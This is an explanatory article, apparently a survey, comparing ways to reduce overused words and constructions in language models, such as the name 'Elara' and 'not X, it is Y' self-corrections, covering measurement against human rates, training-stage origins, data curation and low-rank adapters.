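# Reducing unwanted style in language models: data curation, low-rank adapters, preference optimisation, decoding-time control and activation steering compared

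## What unwanted style is, how it is measured and where the methods act

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent prose but overuse some words, names and constructions. A *style tic* is a word, phrase or construction that a model uses much more often than people do in the same kind of text. One familiar tic is to reject one description and then offer a grander one. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, gives a typical example: "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Several models also keep naming a character Elara when users ask for a story. Readers have learned to spot these tics, and *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that people outside research list "X rather than Y" contrasts among the machine habits that annoy them.

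Five kinds of method can reduce style tics. Developers can change the training data, train a small detachable adapter, or optimise the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Whoever runs the model can also change how it chooses words during generation, or shift its internal activations.

The two examples pose different problems for these methods. People almost never need the name Elara when they write, and a program can find it by matching five letters. The denial-and-upgrade construction has no fixed wording, and people sometimes need it. For example, a doctor may need to tell a patient that the pain comes from the hip and not the back.

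### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, mention "catatonic", which can split into "cat" and "atonic". At each step the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are its *activations*. The last layer yields a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A token with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

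$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose that "Elara" and "Nadia" are single tokens and that "Elara" has a logit two points higher. The model will then pick "Elara" about 7.4 times as often ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), and lowering its logit by two points would make the names equally likely. Sampling draws one token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates. The model appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

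So a style tic is a matter of probability across many answers. The model also writes it from left to right, one token at a time. After "This is not a course" the text could still go anywhere, and a program that watches for the tic can only recognise it some tokens later. A human writer would delete the sentence and redraft. Boggia points out that a model has no such private draft, so any tendency it acquired in training appears unedited in the output. This applies less to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. He treats left-to-right generation as an amplifier and looks for the root cause in training.

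### How training sets the odds, and where the methods act

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which logits it computes for a given text. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers. *Preference tuning* follows and uses *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer raters will like, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the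 pairs, without a reward model. A model that has been through this later training is called *instruction-tuned*.

The open model family Olmo 3 illustrates the relative scale of pretraining and post-training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens in the main pretraining run. The ordinary chat version started from a model already fine-tuned for reasoning and was then trained with SFT on about 2.2 million examples, DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs and, finally, reinforcement learning. Some of the SFT examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so a new model can pick up the habits of older ones.

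Each of the five methods takes hold at a different point on this path.

| Method | What it changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training data | The text or example answers the model learns from | Before a training run |
| Preference optimisation | The model's weights, through chosen and rejected answers or tokens | During training |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | A small trained addition beside frozen weights | Trained once, then attached, scaled or removed |
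| Decoding-time control | Logits, probabilities or the choice of token | While the model writes |
| Activation steering | Activations inside the layers | While the model writes |

The table mixes different kinds of things, which causes much confusion in comparisons. Training data and preference pairs are signals that carry information about which style to prefer. An adapter stores what the model learns from a signal and is useless without one. Boggia trained one adapter on preference pairs with DPO and another on plain example answers with SFT. Paech and colleagues also stored the effect of their preference training in an adapter. Adapters and DPO are therefore not alternatives, and many people use both at once.

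Decoding-time control and steering work without changing the weights, but they can also supply data for the training methods. Paech and colleagues use a *backtracking sampler*, which detects a banned pattern, returns to its first token and chooses again. Each return gives them a new preference pair.

### Counting against a human baseline

Every one of these methods needs a number to push down, and researchers have mostly used one of two. Paech and colleagues divide the frequency of a pattern $p$ in model text by its frequency in human text:

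$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Each model wrote 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. The human frequencies came from wordfreq, a general list of word frequencies, for single words, and from Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books for longer phrases. With gemma-3-12b, an open Google model, the ratio of model to human frequency was 85,513 for "Elara", 3,833 for "unsettlingly" and 1,192 for the word sequence "heart hammered ribs" (the count leaves out small words such as "against"). The ratio for the construction "It's not X, it's Y" reached only 6.3, and only in some models.

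These ratios are useful for ranking words and constructions by overuse, but they are a poor measure of how much the overuse bothers readers. When people hardly ever write a name, the human rate is close to zero, so even a modest number of uses by a model produces a huge ratio. Comparing a model's fiction with a general word list inflates the ratios for invented names further. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) report a related problem in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, where the base model Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated it 308 times. Their figures for "tapestry" are more informative because they include both the ratio for GPT-4o (155) and the share of its outputs that contain the word (23%). A construction used at six times the human rate may well bother readers more than a name used at 85,000 times the human rate, if the construction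 appears in every other answer.

Boggia's measure ties the comparison to a genre. *Density* is the number of occurrences per 10,000 words, and the *human rate* is the density of the same pattern in human writing of the same genre. His Epanorthosis Index, after the classical name for self-correction as a figure of speech, is the model's density in genre $g$ divided by the human rate:

$$EI_g = \frac{D_g}{H_g}$$

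An index of 1 means that models use the construction as often as people do. The index is 33.5 / 14.9 = 2.2 for oratory and 1.3 / 8.2, or about 0.2, for informal answers to questions, so the models overuse the construction in speeches and underuse it in casual explanation.

| Genre | Human rate | Model density | Index | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
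| Academic abstract | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal Q&A | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essay | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The p column estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, and it gives little reason for confidence. Boggia ran seven tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, that gives about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, and he says that neither of his two notable results would survive a strict correction.

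The samples are small as well. The informal model text is only 21 windows of a few hundred words each, so a density of 1.3 per 10,000 words corresponds to roughly one occurrence. All the model text comes from three sizes of Claude, which share one tuning process, yet their rates in oratory differ widely. The smallest model's rate was 15 per 10,000 words, about the same as the human rate, while the two larger models' rates were 37 and 46. The human orators include Jefferson and Lincoln, and nineteenth-century speakers may have corrected themselves at a different rate from modern ones.

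### What a noisy detector does to the human rate

A more awkward problem is the accuracy of the detector, the program that counts the construction. Boggia tested an Italian version on 206 passages that two people had annotated by hand. The annotators often disagreed about what counts as a genuine correction (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.35). Against their reconciled labels, the Italian detector's precision, the share of its hits that are genuine, was 0.82 on model text and 0.17 on human text. Precision was lower on human text because people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrast, which the detector also counts, while models write the construction in its textbook form. Boggia did not validate the English detector used for the table above.

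This uneven precision distorts the human rate much more than the models' rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the Italian figures held for English oratory. Only about 2.5 of the measured human rate of 14.9 would then be genuine corrections, compared with about 27.5 of the models' 33.5. The index would be near 11, so the published 2.2 would be far too low. In informal answers, the same adjustment gives about 1.1 against 1.4, which removes most of the apparent underuse.

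Missed cases could have the opposite effect. The detector found only about half of the genuine corrections overall and one in seven in transcribed speech, where Italians mark corrections with words such as *cioè* ("that is") that it does not look for. If it misses more in human text than in model text, the human rate is higher than the adjusted figure suggests. The precision estimates are also uncertain, since Boggia's totals imply that they rest on about 22 hits in model text and 29 in human text.

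A model tuned until the detector flags it at the human rate would still produce nearly five times as many genuine corrections as a person (0.82 / 0.17), because most of what the detector flags in human text is false alarms. This assumes that the precision figures still hold after tuning and that the detector misses the same share of genuine corrections in both kinds of text.

### Where the tics come from

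Base models mostly show less of the overuse than instruction-tuned models, which suggests that it doesn't come straight from the pretraining text. Reinhart and colleagues took about 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive chunks of roughly 500 words from each. They gave the first chunk to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second chunk. They compared 66 features from the linguist Douglas Biber, such as passives and nouns built from verbs.

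Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") 2 to 5 times as often as people did. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human writing on such features, and bigger models did no better than smaller ones. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found that a Llama 3.1 base model was closest to human style overall.

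The training that turns a base model into a finished chatbot is therefore a likely cause. But that training includes both SFT and preference tuning, and Reinhart and colleagues say they cannot narrow the cause down because developers do not document the process.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to narrow down why ChatGPT overuses certain words. They identified 21 such words whose frequency in biomedical abstracts had jumped without an obvious reason; "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words between 2020 and 2024. They did not find these words unusually common in the kind of text that models train on. Llama 2's chat version predicted abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT better than its base version did, which fits tuning as the cause. But when the researchers asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, the result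 was inconclusive.

Juzek and Ward had more success with their second attempt, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's output and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. They then built 30 pairs of abstracts, similar in length and content, in which one abstract had many of the words that tuning had boosted and the other had few. Participants from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 usable ratings.

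That preference is tiny but statistically solid. Juzek and Ward argue that such a preference would go unnoticed in any one comparison and still become entrenched over very many of them. In pairs where the richer version contained "nuanced", however, only 46.6% chose it, perhaps because people had come to recognise the word. Juzek and Ward also assume that SFT contributes nothing to word overuse, since nobody has shown that it does.

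Later evidence casts doubt on that assumption, at least for constructions. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y" in twelve open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of training. Its density rose from base model to SFT in all five families, and again from SFT to DPO in both families where a DPO stage was available. In the public preference data for those two families, the share of answers containing the construction was also higher among chosen answers than among rejected ones, by 14.7% in one dataset and 26.5% in the other.

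The study is observational, and no one has yet repeated the training with the construction removed from the pairs. The open models are also poorly suited to finding the cause, since ten of the twelve used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, below the human reference of 0.942. Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human density, but outsiders cannot inspect their training stages.

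Peng and colleagues add a plausible mechanism. They gave reward models an original sentence and a reordered version ("Y, not X"). Three of the five models scored the original higher in 68 to 77% of untied comparisons, even where the correction served no purpose. Two large models acting as judges also chose the construction more often than the alternative, and did so equally often whether or not the context called for it. Training on such scores would reward the tic. The finding is also a reason to doubt the many style experiments that use a model to judge which text reads better.

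Tuning can also make a stylistic tic less common. In a small test, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found four em dashes in 8,186 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in 9,241 words from the instruction-tuned version. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced behavioural quirks that SFT had introduced into Tülu 3, an open model family, and found that later stages sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened them, unpredictably. In OLMo 2, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that SFT narrowed the range of the 7-billion-parameter model's stories most (a 42.3% drop, against 20.5% for DPO), while DPO had the larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. Most tics most likely come from training after the base model, but the stage responsible seems to vary with the tic and the model, so repairing only the preference data may miss the cause.

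### Calibration or elimination

Researchers also disagree about how far to reduce a pattern. Paech and colleagues aim for *elimination* and score a method by the percentage of banned patterns it removes. Boggia argues for *calibration*, which means bringing a pattern to the human rate for its genre. The two aims nearly coincide for "Elara", because the human rate is close to zero, but they conflict for "Not X. It is Y", which human writers do use. A method that removes every instance of that construction scores 100% on Paech and colleagues' measure but overshoots Boggia's target, as Boggia's own adapter did at full strength.

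Elimination needs only a list of unwanted patterns. It doesn't need the rate at which humans use them, which is hard to measure, as the noise in Boggia's detector shows. It also leaves some room for context, since the sampler of Paech and colleagues can suppress "tapestry" in general but allow it when a user asks for an essay about tapestries. Calibration is better for constructions that have a proper use, but it is harder to carry out and may require a model to use a pattern more often in some genres. If the low figure for informal answers is real, a calibrated model would have to correct itself more often in those answers, which a suppression tool cannot achieve.

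Peng and colleagues cast doubt on both aims. They sorted 307 model uses of the Mandarin construction by whether the context called for the correction. Four uses (1.3%) were defective, and 52.8% were optional, meaning correct but unneeded. Of 33 human uses, 33.3% were optional. The human sample is small, and the labels for the model texts were assigned by a language model and then audited by the researchers. Still, the figures suggest that suppressing the construction would remove many good sentences along with the unneeded ones. A model that matched the human rate but kept its present mix of uses would still make unneeded corrections more often than human writers do.

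## Changing the training data

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, so the most direct way to get rid of a style tic is to take it out of the examples. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The loss counts every token of the example as correct, including a needless "not just". If 20% of the examples follow a certain kind of opening with a denial, the model gets the lowest loss by giving the denial a probability of 20%. If developers cut that share to 5%, the best probability falls to 5% too. The finished model then needs no extra program, adapter or instruction when it runs.

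Changing the training data works only if the model learned the tic from the examples, and there is decent evidence that models learn much of it in post-training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the continuations from post-trained models and 9.2% of those from base models. But a detector responds to style as a whole, and the comparison does not separate SFT from preference tuning.

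Cleaner instruction data would not necessarily remove stylistic habits learned in pretraining. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that five base models diverged from human style on 15 to 20 of 24 features, compared with 18 to 22 for five instruction-tuned models.

### How one model's style gets into another

Many example answers come from other models. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) recommends pairing human requests with model-written answers and reports state-of-the-art results for the practice. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces that two other models had produced, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

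Models trained on such answers pick up their author's sentence patterns. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained "student" copies of GPT-2, a small older model, each on text from one of five larger "teacher" models. They reduced the students' output to sequences of four parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, preposition, noun. A simple classifier using the most common sequences picked the right teacher in roughly 50 to 70% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Measures of overall similarity between the texts did little better than chance. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found the same kind of inheritance in answers held out from training, even after the researchers removed formatting markers that the students might have copied.

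Both studies show that style transfers from teacher to student, but neither compares the students' usage with the rate in human writing, so they don't show how much of the overuse transfers. They do suggest that deleting "delve" from a teacher's answers would not remove the constructions the teacher uses often.

The harm from model-written text in pretraining is less clear. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* suggests that davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, wrote in a fairly human style partly because it was the last model in the comparison to train without such text. But the Llama 3.1 base model came later and scored best overall, so model-written pretraining text can't be decisive by itself.

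### Pruning the examples

Pruning is the simplest of the three operations. Developers score every example in the instruction data for the unwanted style, drop those that score too high, and train on the rest. They could instead keep just enough of the high-scoring examples for the style to appear as often as it does in human writing. Boggia recommends pruning promotional and template-heavy examples but does not test the method.

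Scoring the text accurately is difficult. On human text, a filter built on Boggia's Italian detector would delete about five ordinary contrasts for every correction it was meant to remove. It would make far fewer wrong deletions in model-written text, so a developer could reasonably apply it only to model-written answers, although it would still miss about half of the corrections.

Filtering with even a perfect detector would delete sentences worth keeping. Peng and colleagues used a decision tree to separate needed corrections from unneeded ones, and it is a better basis for filtering because it takes the context into account. They give the example "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". The correction is useful if the user has said that a faster CPU didn't help. It is unneeded if nobody has mentioned the CPU, or if the answer has already ruled it out.

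Sorting examples this way is slow and somewhat subjective. Two annotators with a background in linguistics agreed on the main category in 77 of 100 cases. The construction's position may be a clue that is quicker to check. In the model answers that Peng and colleagues examined, the median position was 34% of the way through the answer for needed corrections and 86% for redundant ones. About a third of the redundant ones followed a cue announcing a summary. Closing restatements would therefore be a sensible first target for a filter.

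There is little direct evidence that pruning reduces a style tic. The closest test is in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and DPO on Dolci, an open post-training dataset, while trying to suppress one stylistic format at a time. One method filtered individual tokens with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations. Token filtering was among the best methods for reducing stylised formatting overall, but it also changed the rates of formats that the researchers had not targeted. The probe seems to have detected stylised text in general. The experiment also concerns formatting and filters tokens, so it is weak evidence of how dropping whole examples would affect "Not X. It is Y".

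*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose team tracks response length, formatting and emoji in the training data, then again in the model's output after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Most of these features are easy to count because they depend only on the response. The same approach would work for counting uses of the name "Elara", but it could not tell a needed correction from an empty one, because that depends on what came before the response.

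### Pairing each sentence with a plain paraphrase

Pruning removes an example's useful content along with its style, and it may not teach the model what to write instead. Boggia's alternative is to search a corpus for the construction and rewrite each instance. In his example, "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" becomes "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change".

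A filter then keeps only pairs whose meanings are very similar. Such filters usually turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the two lists are. Boggia ended up with 797 pairs. Developers can replace the original with the plain version in the instruction data, or keep both as a preference pair. Boggia used the plain versions to train an adapter, which removed nearly all instances of the construction.

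Boggia's example shows why the similarity filter's output needs checking. Read literally, the original says that the speaker is not a consultant, and the paraphrase says that he is. Nobody would take the slogan literally, so the paraphrase loses nothing important. But if a doctor writes "The pain comes from your hip, not your back" and the paraphrase is "The pain comes from your hip", a patient worried about a slipped disc loses the part that answered the question, even though the two sentences are very similar. Boggia warns that embedding similarity is poor at catching fine shifts of meaning and recommends human checks.

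Careful editing can also go wrong. Peng and colleagues made minimally edited versions of about 300 answers for their experiments on reward models, and later had to repair 67 of those versions, from 35 answers.

Using a language model for this work adds two further risks. A model that writes the paraphrases may replace one tic with its own, because sentence patterns pass readily from teacher to student. A model that checks their quality may score the originals higher, as the judges that Peng and colleagues tested did. A filter with that bias would tend to remove the sentences the developer wanted to add.

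### Using human prose as the target

The third operation replaces the model-written answers with human writing. People seldom write in response to a chatbot prompt, so developers start with a human text and have a model write a request that the text could have answered. The model being trained then learns to produce the human text in response to the model-written request.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They bought the e-books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author, with the description as the prompt and the original excerpt as the answer.

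Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a given author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task without fine-tuning, using a prompt with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage.

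| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, such as 8.16 for the experts' 74%. It is easy to misread that as eight wins for every loss. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds: $(0.74/0.26)^2 \approx 8.1$. The experts actually chose the fine-tuned model's passage about three times as often as the human one. (The prompted column converts the published ratios by the same rule.)

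Machine detection fell even more sharply. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. The 3% is one passage out of 30, because each fine-tuned model contributed only one.

The study also found that experts judged prompted passages less favourably when their detection scores were higher, and that the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After fine-tuning, this share was 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

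Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between \$25 and \$276 per author, with a median of \$81. This excludes the editing needed to turn the raw output into a publishable book. Fine-tuning on authors with more text did not give better results, so a modest amount of good prose may be enough for a narrow job.

These results are impressive, but they don't separate the effect of the data from the effect of fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not fine-tune another copy of GPT-4o on model-written passages of the same length and content, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the human prose. The prompted condition also mixes three models. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers after fine-tuning on authors' books, but it also compares fine-tuning with prompting.

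Imitating one novelist in short passages is different from writing plainly about everything, and the evidence that fine-tuning improves the style of ordinary answers is weaker. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025), voters found fine-tuned models more human-like than the official instruction-tuned versions. But most of the voters were high-school students, and the researchers removed all emoji from the answers before the vote, so the results don't reflect one of the more obvious signs of chatbot style.

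A developer who wanted human targets for a general assistant would have to match genres as well. By Boggia's count, people correct themselves about twelve times as often in speeches as in encyclopedia articles, so a model trained on speeches would learn the wrong rate for explanation. Recent text may also contain the tics already, so Boggia took his human samples from before the spread of chatbots where he could. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on an author's collected works to emulate the author should not count as fair use under American copyright law.

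### What happens after the data has changed

Better examples improve a model only after the next training run, and Boggia lists this slow feedback as the main risk of the approach. The developer has no setting to adjust after training, so if the model now omits corrections that readers need, the developer has to change the data and train again. People who use a commercial model through a chat window can't change its data or retrain it.

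Later training can also undo the effect of cleaning the SFT data. In the Tülu 3 models that Peng and colleagues examined, the density of the Mandarin construction rose by 0.019 per 10,000 characters from the base model to SFT, and by a further 0.154 from SFT to DPO. In OLMo 2, the two increases were 0.077 and 0.124. If these differences reflect what each stage taught, perfectly clean SFT data would have prevented about a tenth of the total rise in Tülu 3 and under 40% in OLMo 2. That assumption is very uncertain, and the SFT increase in OLMo 2 becomes a decrease when the researchers exclude truncated answers. Still, a developer who cleans the SFT data has good reason to correct the preference data too, and to count the tic again after every stage.

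## Training a detachable low-rank adapter

A developer can train a model on better examples without changing its original weights. Training instead adjusts an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. If the adapter makes the model worse at something, the developer can switch it off and get the old model back. Anyone who can download an open model can also train an adapter for it, without access to the data or computers that produced the model.

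The usual design is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) to save storage. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and each fully fine-tuned copy takes 350 GB. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning for one job changes the weights in a fairly simple way, so a much smaller set of numbers could describe the change.

### How an adapter changes the weights

Each layer of a language model multiplies its activations by large grids of weights, called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

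$$W' = W + \alpha(BA)$$

Suppose that $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and that the developer chooses a *rank* of 16. Matrix $A$ then condenses 4,096 incoming numbers into 16, and matrix $B$ expands those 16 into 4,096 adjustments to the output. Together they contain

$$(16 \times 4096) + (4096 \times 16) = 131{,}072$$

trainable numbers, compared with $4096^2 = 16{,}777{,}216$ in $W$. That is about 0.8%.

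The low rank limits what the adapter can do, because every adjustment is a mixture of the 16 patterns in the columns of $B$. But the proportions depend on the input, so an adapter can act strongly in one context and hardly at all in another. In principle it could learn to suppress empty corrections and leave useful ones alone, if the training examples show the difference.

The adapter scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts when the model runs. At 0 the model behaves as it did before training, and at 1 the adapter has the strength it had in training. Hu and colleagues multiply $BA$ by a fixed constant during training, which the formula above includes in $BA$. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect at first. Each step adjusts $A$ and $B$ to lower the loss on the examples, while $W$ stays frozen.

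Whether a low-rank adapter can learn as much as full fine-tuning depends largely on the amount of data. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets and fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. LoRA also did worse when the researchers attached adapters only to the attention matrices, which carry information between positions in the text. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a stricter comparison, in which LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

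A gap of that size probably matters little for a style correction trained on a few hundred sentences. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a more practical concern. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA is more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A developer who reuses the learning rate from full fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that the adapter can't learn the style.

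### Training on a compressed model

Training normally needs far more memory than running a model, because the computer keeps extra records for every weight it adjusts. Frozen weights don't need these records, so by training only an adapter, Hu and colleagues cut GPT-3's training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) went further and compressed the frozen weights from 16 bits each to 4. Four bits allow only 16 values. Most weights lie close to zero, so QLoRA spaces the values more tightly there. For each calculation, the software expands the compressed weights to 16 bits. It computes how far the model's predictions were from the example, then passes the error signal back through the frozen layers to the adapter. The adapter stays at 16 bits, so it can still make small adjustments.

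Compressing the base model and training only a low-rank adapter reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on a single professional graphics card. Across four sizes of the LLaMA model and two training datasets, average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 53.1% with the compressed base model and 53.0% without compression. These scores suggest that compression does little harm to the model's general ability, but MMLU can't detect small differences in style.

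### Scoring only the answer

Supervised fine-tuning computes the loss only on the answer's tokens, so the model reads the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. This matters for style because a prompt can contain the tic the developer wants to remove. For example, a user might paste in a chatbot's paragraph and ask for a plainer version. If the loss included the pasted paragraph, the adapter would learn to write the chatbot's prose as well as the plainer version.

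Dettmers and colleagues compared computing the training loss on the answer alone with computing it on both the prompt and the answer. Across four instruction datasets, average MMLU accuracy was 38.6% with the answer alone and 37.5% with both. They did not measure the effect on chat answers, so the main reason to leave out the prompt in style training is the risk that the model learns the tic from it.

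### Merging and detaching

A developer can run a finished adapter beside the model or merge it by calculating $W + \alpha(BA)$ once and storing the result. A merged model is the same size as the original and just as fast. Subtracting $\alpha(BA)$ recovers the original weights, but while the adapter is merged, it applies to every request at the same strength.

Separate adapters are more flexible. Hu and colleagues made a 35 MB adapter for GPT-3, using rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix. A hundred such adapters and one shared base model would need about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Thinking Machines points out that modern serving software can hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for different ones in the same batch. A company could use one adapter for speeches and another for encyclopedia entries, which have very different human rates of correction.

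### Boggia's pilot

Boggia trained an adapter to remove the denial-and-upgrade construction from Italian text. After trying DPO without success, he used SFT with only the plain version from each pair as the target. He trained the rank-32 adapter for three epochs, or passes through the data, on his 797 filtered pairs. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which he compressed to 4 bits so that training would fit on one graphics card. The finished adapter takes up about 250 MB.

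In speeches, promotional texts and argumentative essays, the model used the construction 75.4 times per 10,000 words without the adapter and 1.7 times with it, a drop of about 98%. Boggia read the outputs and found them coherent and on topic. The result shows that an adapter trained on a dataset small enough for one person to check by hand can suppress a construction with no fixed wording.

The adapter also reduced the construction to below the human rate, which Boggia puts at about 12 per 10,000 words for Italian argument and 14 for oratory. This is expected if the training answers never contain the construction. To get closer to the human rate, Boggia lowered the adapter scale. This gave intermediate densities but affected the genres unevenly.

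The exact size of the drop is uncertain. In a second evaluation, which used only six prompts, two for each genre, with six answers to each, the density fell from 61.4 without the adapter to 4.7 with it. Boggia reports no significance test for either evaluation. The density without the adapter differed by 14 between the two evaluations, which is as large as the human rate he was aiming for. The human rates are also uncertain, since the figure for argument comes from a single author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria.

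The detector may overstate the adapter's effect. It matches a few forms, such as *non X ma Y* ("not X but Y"), and the training pairs came from a search for similar forms. A model that avoided those forms but made the same kind of correction in other words would score just as well. Boggia also did not train a comparison adapter on plain Italian prose chosen without regard to the construction, so some of the drop may come from a general shift towards plainer writing.

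His adapter fits only the small open model he trained it on. He measured the overuse in Claude models, whose weights are not public, and did not test whether the same training would work on a model of that class. The most important gap is that he measured only the density of the construction, not whether the content of the answers stayed the same.

### When a correction carries the meaning

Boggia considers *content drift* the main risk of a style adapter. While suppressing a surface pattern, the adapter may also remove corrections that readers need or change what the text says.

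Suppose a patient asks about new asthma tablets. Without an adapter, the model would answer, "The tablets are not a replacement for your inhaler, but an addition to it." With the adapter, it might write, "Use the tablets as well as your inhaler", which is plainer and gives the same advice. But it might also write, "The tablets control your asthma", and the patient could conclude that the inhaler is no longer necessary. Both of the adapter's answers have a density of zero, so they would score equally well on Boggia's measure.

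Such losses are hard to spot when the model writes an answer from scratch with the adapter on. The adapter changes the probabilities from the first word, so there is no earlier draft to compare the answer with. A developer can switch the adapter off and generate a second answer, but two answers to the same question differ in many ways by chance. The developer would need to generate many answers and have readers check whether each one still contains the essential facts.

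Boggia suggests adding a penalty to the training loss when an answer's meaning differs from that of a reference text. The penalty would use the same kind of similarity scores as his paraphrase filter, so he recommends human checks here too. A simpler precaution is to include answers with necessary corrections in the training data, so that the adapter doesn't learn to avoid all corrections.

### An adapter that rewrites finished text

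An adapter can also edit an existing paragraph. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) describes InMyStyle, a system that rewrites AI-edited text in a particular user's style. Each user has a separate adapter, and all processing happens on the user's own computer. The model receives a paragraph without any instruction and returns a new version.

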